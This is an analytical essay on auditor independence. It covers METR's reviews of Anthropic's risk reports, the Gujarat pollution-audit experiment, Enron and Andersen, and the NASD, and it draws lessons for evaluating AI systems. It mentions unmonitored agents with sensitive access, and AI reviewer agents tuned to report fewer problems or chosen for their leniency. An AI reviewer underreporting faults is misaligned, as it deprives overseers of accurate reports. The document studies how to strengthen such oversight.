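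The staff survey became the central issue in May, when METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's relevant tests, so the claim depended mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

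METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 2 per cent and one who thought it was 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer. Anthropic stated in the survey's title and opening line that it would use the survey to decide whether a stricter safety level applied. One heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

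Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure but said that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

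METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field. The survey results would have looked much the same across a wide range of staff opinion, so they should hardly have changed a reader's mind. The evidence that persuaded METR came from outside the company, and much of it existed only because Anthropic had released the model. Public use can't provide such evidence about a model that a company keeps for internal use.

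Anthropic had the right to veto the May review but did not exercise it, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This reduces the problem of uninformative silence that Dye identified, because readers would have had grounds for suspicion if the review had never appeared.

For both reports, METR published separate reviews of Anthropic's original text and of the version METR expected after corrections. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original text first. A reader who saw only the corrected version would overrate the self-audit, because some of the faults METR found would already be gone.

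### What a company's admissions are worth

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned. Claude is the subject of that assessment, so its approval would add little. The report's admissions are more informative. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous content), and it revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risks as a result.

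*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other incidents from the same document. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The document also covers further grading pressure on chains of thought, a subject on which METR's questions led to a correction in 2025. Outsiders would have been unlikely to discover any of this, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent it.

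It is harder to say whether readers should also trust the company more because it admitted them. The best evidence comes from environmental law, where the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile moved inspections away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that they were right to do so.

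In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean compliance records, but they found no such evidence for facilities with more problematic histories. The violations that firms disclose under the policy also tend to be minor, and are more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. A firm's willingness to disclose a late form may therefore be weak evidence that it would disclose a serious leak.

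By analogy, an AI developer's admissions should earn it more trust if it also has a good record that someone else has checked. Environmental regulators could look up a facility's past compliance, but AI developers have little comparable history, and outside reviews such as METR's are only beginning to create one. The comparison is also loose because Toffel and Short studied firms that admitted breaking the law, whereas many of the faults in Anthropic's report were departures from its own standards or intentions.

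### When the outside reviewer can't show the evidence

METR reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Such a review can expose a weak argument but is much less likely to expose a false factual claim. For the part on automated research, METR investigated inside Anthropic.

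Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

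The investigators examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

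Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the data, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR had read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but "below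 two" could mean 1.1 as easily as 1.97, so it resembled the broad favourable message in Crawford and Sobel's model.

The difference mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

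In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in a securities filing the same week, Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

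This review gave readers a stronger reason to change their minds about the facts than any of the others did. The earlier reviews mostly lowered confidence in Anthropic's arguments without overturning its conclusions. In November, someone who had read only Anthropic's public report would have believed the company was still below an important threshold, while an outsider with access to the private figures thought it might not be.

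However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not examine it for themselves. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

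METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of a redacted self-audit usually have only the company's word that the missing passages don't affect the conclusions, but here METR, an outside organization, had read them and could say how much they mattered.

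Even METR had incomplete access. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR acknowledges, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

Readers of the November assessment therefore rely on METR's judgement, whereas readers of the August report had to rely on Anthropic's. METR has less to gain than Anthropic from a low estimate, although it depends on Anthropic for access. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it apparently did not set out to confirm a high estimate either. A second evaluator with the same access could check whether METR read the evidence correctly, but nobody can check this from the published material alone.

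## What happens when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its investigation, which is unusual for an outside auditor. In most audit markets, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a fault may lose a customer. That may lower r, the chance that the auditor reports a fault it has noticed. It can also lower c, because an auditor who intends to report good news has little reason to look closely. Measuring these effects requires a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of something the auditor has already reported on. Back-checks are rare, and some of the most thorough were done at factories in Gujarat, India.

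### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its air and water discharges, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original rules, the plant hired and paid the firm. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

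In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, to two years of reformed audits.

| | Old system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
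| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None, except for a surprise sample late in the study | 20 per cent of readings, on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors in the reformed system knew the odds of a back-check but not which plants the colleges would visit. The back-checks worked much like the planted faults in Rahman's model, since pollution varies and an auditor who hasn't measured it can't know what a second visit will find.

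Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The false readings were concentrated just below the limit, with 73 per cent of the auditors' figures falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check figures. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one in this range because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

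Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system overstated the share of compliant readings by 29 percentage points. The reform cut this to about five points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Assuming auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, they reported 35 per cent of violations to the regulator under the old system (15.5 of the 44.3 in every 100 readings) and 86 per cent under the reformed one (33.1 of 38.5). On the same assumption, a reading reported as compliant had about a one in three chance of being over the limit in the old system and about an 8 per cent chance in the new one.

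Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower under the reformed rules, so the reform changed how firms behaved and didn't merely attract honest ones.

The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, emissions from plants in the reformed system averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28 per cent reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

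Nearly all of the improvement came from the heaviest polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. More honest audits changed how the heaviest polluters behaved because those plants had reason to fear the regulator, which punished large violations far more often than small ones. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

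Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus had an effect. The researchers also argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. A firm known for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned, whatever the back-checks found.

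This matters because Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015 it introduced random assignment and fixed fees, using software that leaves officials no say in who audits whom. But on-site back-checks were still not in place four years later, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the body that funded the study. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the practicable suggestions. Nobody has shown that the reduced version works as well, and without back-checks it would be hard to find out. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

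### Future fees from one client, and from all the others

Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could, at least on paper, be struck off for it. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor may be reluctant to upset a client even when the current fee is small. A first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Suppose the first costs £120,000 and each later one £80,000. Changing auditors is inconvenient for the client, so the existing firm can charge slightly more than its costs, say £90,000, without losing the work. Rival firms know this and bid low for the first audit. A firm that expects to stay for five years can offer it for £80,000, lose £40,000, and earn that back at £10,000 a year over the next four years.

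If the client dismisses the firm after the first year, the firm loses the £40,000. A critical report puts that money at risk because clients are more likely to change auditors after receiving one, according to *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006).

Future fees from other clients can also keep an auditor honest, because it could lose them if it were caught hiding a fault. Suppose a firm has 50 equally profitable clients, one of which will leave unless the firm hides a fault. If the firm would lose all its clients on exposure, hiding the fault is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 2 per cent. For a firm with two clients, the threshold is 50 per cent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, therefore treats a spread of income across many clients as the most important private safeguard, and sees the role of regulation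 as supporting such safeguards.

There is evidence that reputation restrains auditors. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of American audits, found that among companies that might be in financial trouble, the larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the coming year. If dependence on fees were the stronger force, auditors should have gone easiest on those clients. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

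The failure of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, shows the limits of this restraint. Andersen had many clients to lose. In the 1990s its client Waste Management overstated profits by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the accurate figures. Andersen survived that scandal. It also audited Enron, an energy company that bought consulting from it and exchanged staff with it. Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron. Enron then cut its reported profits by $650 million and went bankrupt in 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm closed before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

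The loss of its reputation destroyed Andersen, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money. Moore and colleagues point out that a firm's interests and those of its staff can differ. The partner in charge of a large account may depend on that one client for a career, even if the firm does not, and is then in the same position as an auditor with very few clients. Lawsuits also come late, and they reach only the worst cases. Congress weakened them in 1995 by limiting an accounting firm's liability in securities fraud cases to its own share of the blame.

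In 2003, soon after the Enron scandal, auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions to the clients whose fees they depended on most. Kao, Li and Zhang examined data through 2011 in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity* and found little such pattern after 2003. They think the earlier caution was probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny.

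Reputation and liability depend on the chance that someone else will discover what the auditor missed. That chance is fairly good when a large listed company goes bankrupt, because creditors and courts then go through the accounts. It was close to zero in Gujarat before the reform, when the regulator barely read the reports and nobody measured the pollution again.

### Does consulting for a client spoil the audit?

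The consulting fees Enron paid its auditor drew particular attention because the whole profession had come to rely on such work. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66 per cent of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70 per cent of their profits. A company can cut back on consulting more quietly than it can dismiss its auditor, so these fees seem to give it a convenient way to put pressure on the auditor.

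The evidence that auditors go easier on clients who pay them more is mixed. The studies that Moore and colleagues cite in support include one from 2002 by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, which used fee data that US companies had only just begun to disclose. Companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates rather than cash. Both are possible signs that managers were adjusting the figures and auditors were letting them. But the study found no link between consulting fees and meeting other profit targets that managers might have wanted to reach.

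DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, which an auditor who wants to please a client has reason to withhold. They found no significant link between these opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees, and the result held under several other methods of analysis.

The two results can both be true. An auditor might accept a generous estimate in an ordinary year but still warn of a looming bankruptcy, because the bankruptcy would expose the auditor's silence. Neither study could compare the auditors' work with the truth, whereas the back-checks in Gujarat could. Companies also chose how much consulting to buy, and a fast-growing or complicated company may both need more advice and have larger accruals.

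Later work hasn't settled whether consulting fees make auditors lenient. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher consulting fees issued fewer going-concern opinions to companies in distress. This may reflect leniency, or the auditors may have known their clients well enough to have good grounds for expecting them to survive. The profession has long argued that consulting teaches auditors things that improve their audits. Consulting fees may well do harm in some cases, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat on companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

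### Customers who shop for leniency

Vehicle emissions tests are closer to the Gujarat case, because millions of small customers choose among private testing stations and most want their cars to pass. In studies collected by Raji and colleagues, including work by Bennett and co-authors, car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one and are significantly less likely to return to a station that has failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell the owner other services are more likely to pass cars that don't meet the standard.

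Adding more emissions testing stations makes the test more lenient, because competition usually makes businesses serve their customers better, and these customers want a pass. Each station has to worry about losing car owners to other stations, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in where the owners go. This can happen without bribes. If some stations are stricter than others for whatever reason, customers will drift towards the lenient ones, and the strict ones will shrink or become more lenient.

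Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company or bank is to repay its bonds. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but in the 1970s they began to charge the borrowers instead, and most large agencies still do.

Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of how this arrangement affects credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two ratings of the same companies, one from an agency paid by borrowers and one from an agency paid by investors. The gap was wider where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The agency's business-minded rating team was less accurate than its internal surveillance team, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency,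 its reputation can't explain why one was more accurate. Raji and colleagues link this gap to the rating team's direct contact with clients.

Neither study assigned payment at random, so other factors could explain their results. But the studies used different methods, and both found effects in the same direction as the experiment in Gujarat.

### Bias without corruption

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption, in which an auditor knows the truth and chooses not to report it, is the exception. People tend to notice and remember evidence for the conclusion they want to reach, and they examine evidence against it more critically. An auditor can therefore sincerely believe a judgement that the client's interests have shaped.

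Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors are more likely to approve a company's accounting when they work for that company. The participants were 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five short cases in which a company's accounting was debatable. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it. The cases were otherwise identical. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29 per cent of cases, and those working for the investor in 21 per cent.

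The difference is modest and only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.037). When the auditors had to propose the right accounting treatment themselves, the difference was not statistically significant. On the other hand, there was no real client and no money at stake. The participants had also recently left Arthur Andersen, whose collapse should have put them on their guard, and their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

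Two further experiments tested whether members of the public could drop the bias when they had a reason to. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then gave an estimate of its value that only the researchers would see, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

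The payment scheme made no significant difference to these private estimates. Advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from helping their side, were biased too. In the last experiment, all the advisers received a flat fee. Those who never met the person they worked for were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance. Knowing whose side they are on seems to be enough to bias advisers.

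Fixed fees may therefore not remove the whole problem if the auditor still thinks of the company as the client. This kind of bias also leaves no incriminating letter for an investigator to find. In Moore and colleagues' account of how it can grow, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, accepts something slightly worse the next because objecting would mean admitting the first mistake, and within four years is helping to conceal what the company is doing. This account is plausible and fits what is known about Andersen, but the experiments tested single judgements, not gradual change over several years.

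### How well the remedies work

In June 2000, before Enron collapsed, the US securities regulator, the SEC, proposed to ban auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The large accounting firms lobbied against the plan, and the SEC settled for making companies disclose the fees. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and required independent directors on the committee that oversees the auditor. It also created a national board to oversee audit firms.

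The ban on combined services did not cover tax advice, and the new board could grant exemptions, but it did reduce consulting by auditors. *Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management in the Pre-SOX and Post-SOX Eras* used the size of the reduction at each company to identify the auditors most likely to have lacked independence beforehand. Companies with larger reductions had used discretionary accruals more before the Act, but only the kind that lowers reported profit, whereas Enron had overstated its profit. The ban removes an obvious conflict of interest, but there is little proof that it has made audits more accurate.

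Rotating the lead partner is supposed to bring in someone with no past decisions to defend. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change. That suggests new partners notice things their predecessors let pass. Moore and colleagues object that the new partner still works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

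Changing the whole firm would go further, because it limits how many years of future fees a firm can lose by being honest and means a rival will soon read the old auditor's work. Three former SEC chairmen recommended it to Congress in 2002, without success. Moore and Bazerman (2012), in *How can we prevent another Enron or worse*, urged the oversight board to require it and complained that the industries concerned attend the board's hearings but the investors who would benefit don't. The main argument against it is that the new firm may miss things while it learns the client's business. Rotation also may not be enough to prevent false reports. Under Gujarat's old system, plants had to change audit firms at least every three years, but false reports were still the norm, presumably because a plant could choose another lenient firm.

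Audit committees move the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors. In a review of auditor independence, the legal scholar Gelter and a co-author report that these committees often fail as monitors, largely because company insiders influence them. Insiders can therefore still influence the choice of auditor through the directors. Gelter and the co-author propose giving public investors more seats and more power on the committee.

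Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the audited party. It has the best evidence behind it, but it was tested only as part of a package of reforms, over two years, in one heavily industrial state. A textile plant's chimney is also simpler to audit than a bank. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books. They also warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings.

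Researchers disagree about how much proof a reform needs. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used such arguments to protect a system that paid it well. The Gujarat results, which came seven years later, strengthen their argument. They also support Nelson's call for data, because reasoning about incentives alone could not have shown that a package of this kind would remove four fifths of the false reports.

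### What carries over to AI evaluators

An AI evaluator can be an organisation whose staff test AI systems, or an AI agent that examines the work of other agents. Most of this evidence applies directly to organisations, because their staff have careers, colleagues and clients, as other auditors do. They may be in a worse position than accountants, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems. An evaluator that depends on those companies' fees is more like the auditor with two clients than the one with 50.

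The finding that carries over most clearly to AI evaluators is that customers shop for leniency. This works even when no evaluator is biased or greedy. Suppose an operator can choose among five AI reviewers, each of which independently misses a certain fault 20 per cent of the time. If the operator picks one in advance, the fault has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in the report. If it tries all five in private and publishes the most favourable report, that chance drops to 33 per cent, because the fault appears only if every reviewer catches it. A factory owner would have to pay for five audits to do this, whereas an operator can do it in an afternoon and can also reword a reviewer's instructions until the results improve. Having an outsider assign the reviewer at random would prevent this, as long as the operator can't discard a report it dislikes.

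Back-checks can also be used in audits of AI agents, where they should be easier to do. The colleges in Gujarat had to return to a plant days later, when its emissions might have changed. If an operator has kept complete records, a second evaluator can examine exactly what the first one saw. The outsider who orders the back-checks can also have them done on far more than 20 per cent of cases. As with the factories, accurate reports will change an operator's conduct only if somebody acts on them.

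The evidence on pay applies to AI agents indirectly. An agent earns no fee and has no client to lose, but the company that sells it earns fees and can lose clients. That company may notice that customers prefer reviewers that report few problems, and adjust its agent to report fewer. The agent then behaves like a lenient testing station, even though it has no stake in the outcome. The accuracy bonus has a closer equivalent, because a developer can reward a reviewer during training for findings that agree with back-checks.

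Other parts of the evidence depend on human psychology. A fresh copy of an agent does not hope for a job with the client and has no earlier mistakes to be embarrassed about, so rotating auditors would do little. Rotation could matter for an agent that keeps notes between audits, because a record of past approvals may lead it to approve the same thing again.

It is harder to predict whether an AI reviewer would favour the party it works for, as the auditors in the 2010 experiment did. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman attribute that bias to how people search their memories and justify their own conduct, habits a language model may not share. But models learn from human writing, and a line in the prompt that names the client could still shift the verdict. The experiment is easy to repeat on a model by giving it the same cases and changing only the sentence about who hired it. Thousands of runs would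 clearly show even a difference much smaller than eight percentage points. Any such bias would be easier to remedy than it is in people, because whoever runs the audit can leave that sentence out.

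## When a profession or industry polices its own members

Many professions and industries police their members through a body that those members run or fund. Such a self-regulatory organisation sets rules, investigates complaints and disciplines members who break them. A collective of AI agents that reviews its own members' work has a similar structure, as would an association of AI companies that inspected one another.

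Self-regulation has advantages. In a 1996 report on share dealing, the SEC noted that people in an industry understand its complexities, can respond quickly to problems, save the government money, and can enforce ethical standards that go beyond the law. Insiders should therefore be good at noticing faults, but they may not act on what they notice, and people outside the industry may never hear of it.

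### Why members prefer weak enforcement

In 2005 the economists DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty modelled an association that aims only to make its members as well off as possible. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, explain the model with a numerical example. A client gives money to an adviser, whose investment pays either 200 or 20. The client can't see which, so when it pays 200 the adviser could report 20 and keep the other 180. The association can find out by investigating, which costs money.

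A client can keep the adviser honest through the fear of punishment or through a success fee, paid when the adviser reports the high result. The rarer the investigations, the higher the fee has to be. Suppose, for simplicity, that a caught adviser only has to hand the money back. If the association investigates 67 per cent of low reports, cheating brings in 59 on average, so a fee of 59 is enough. If it investigates 32 per cent, the fee must be 122. The association's members collect these fees, so it has a reason to investigate less than clients would like. But it won't stop investigating altogether, because clients would then take their money elsewhere.

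Advisers in this model never cheat, because clients pay them enough to stay honest. The harm from weak enforcement is high fees, so a lack of scandals is poor evidence that an association enforces its rules well.

The result changes if a government can also investigate, even at four times the cost. The table uses the main version of Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment, in which each side had three choices. Payoffs are in experimental units, with the members' first and the clients' second.

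| Share of low reports the association investigates | Payoffs with no government | Share a government would add | Payoffs with a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 1 | 67% | 8 and 6 |
| 32% | 17 and 7 | 32% | 10 and 9 |
| 67% | 11 and 13 | None | 11 and 13 |

Without government oversight, the association chooses to investigate 32 per cent, because its members then earn 17. Under oversight, the same choice would earn them only 10, because the government would add expensive investigations of its own. The association does better by investigating 67 per cent itself, and the government then adds no investigations. An overseer can thus improve enforcement without investigating anyone, but only if the association believes that the overseer would otherwise investigate.

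Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the two roles for ten rounds. In the last few rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with 11 per cent expected from random choices. By the end, those playing the government nearly always gave the best reply, while those playing the association found it harder to think one step ahead. The players could see everyone's payoffs in a table. The experiment shows that people can learn the logic, but it doesn't establish that real associations follow it.

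Self-regulation can also weaken other checks. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) describes clients who can punish a poor result by taking their business away, without knowing whether anyone cheated. When an association starts to investigate, this can displace the clients' penalty and leave them worse off. Customers could also end up worse off if they relax their own checks because an AI operator publishes self-audits.

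### The missing odd eighths

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) dates from 1939. By the 1990s it owned the Nasdaq stock market and was also the main regulator of the dealers who traded there. These dealers offered to buy each share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the dealers' best buying and selling prices was a cost to investors.

Nasdaq dealers usually quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The SEC found that in most shares they avoided the odd eighths, such as $20⅛, so the gap between their buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents when it might have been 12.5. This could cost an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares an extra $125. Dealers had a convention for which shares to quote this way, and quotes for more than 80 per cent of the US shares in Nasdaq's main tier were consistent with it.

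Senior traders taught the convention to junior ones as the professional way to quote. Dealers who broke it got harassing telephone calls, and some found that others wouldn't trade with them. Yet the Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had expressly agreed on it. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public didn't see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally. That comparison was much like a back-check, because it showed how the dealers priced the same shares when the convention didn't apply.

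The NASD had known about the convention for years. Its trading committee discussed it in June 1990 and decided to leave it to a trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive described the quoting pattern and the pressure on dealers in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The fault had left a record, and people had noticed and reported it internally, but the NASD didn't investigate, act on the reports or tell the public.

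Investors learned of it in May 1994, when the press reported a study by two academics, Christie and Schultz, who had noticed that odd eighths were missing from price data. The NASD responded with public denials and research intended to discredit the finding. One of its contracts with an outside economist let it block publication for $1,000 because, according to an internal memo, poor results might bring bad publicity.

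The SEC traced much of this to the dealers' influence. Member firms were guaranteed a majority on the board, and committees of members could veto disciplinary cases that the staff wanted to bring. Managers asked member firms to rate the examiners who inspected them. Staff worked hard to pursue small firms whose rapid trading the dealers disliked, but did little about dealers who refused to trade at their own advertised prices. The NASD brought six formal cases of this kind against the larger firms from 1991 to 1994, then 13 in 1995 after learning that the SEC was concerned. The 2005 model predicts this reaction to an overseer, but the SEC had formally been the overseer all along, and it accepted that it shared responsibility for watching the market.

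### Separating the regulator from the trade association

In November 1994 the NASD appointed a committee under the former senator Warren Rudman to review its governance, but barred it from examining what the SEC was investigating. The Rudman Committee (1995) nevertheless recommended large changes, and the NASD adopted most of them. It moved regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries, each with equal numbers of directors from inside and outside the industry, and gave outsiders a majority on its main board. In its settlement with the SEC, it also agreed to end the committees' veto over disciplinary cases. It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff.

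Separation gave the regulator's staff more freedom to act, but less contact with the people who watched the trading. Investment Executive reported that, in a later case, Nasdaq employees saw suspicious trading by a member firm and didn't tell the regulatory subsidiary. A reform that makes an auditor more willing to report faults can also make the auditor less likely to hear about them, unless somebody has a duty to pass the information on.

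In 2007 the NASD combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA can ban people from the industry, and it publishes advisers' disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used those records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counted only six of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences and disputes settled in the customer's favour.

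One adviser in 13 had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct were no longer with their firm the following year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. So of every 100 offenders, roughly 50 stayed at their firm and 22 soon joined another. The firms that hired them tended to already employ more advisers with records, and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct.

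Publishing the records did not solve the problem. Egan and colleagues suggest that many customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms that advised ordinary investors, and in counties with older and less educated populations. The study shows that a power to exclude members has a limited effect if they can move to a more tolerant firm. It includes only misconduct that came to light, and it can't show that a government agency would have done better than FINRA.

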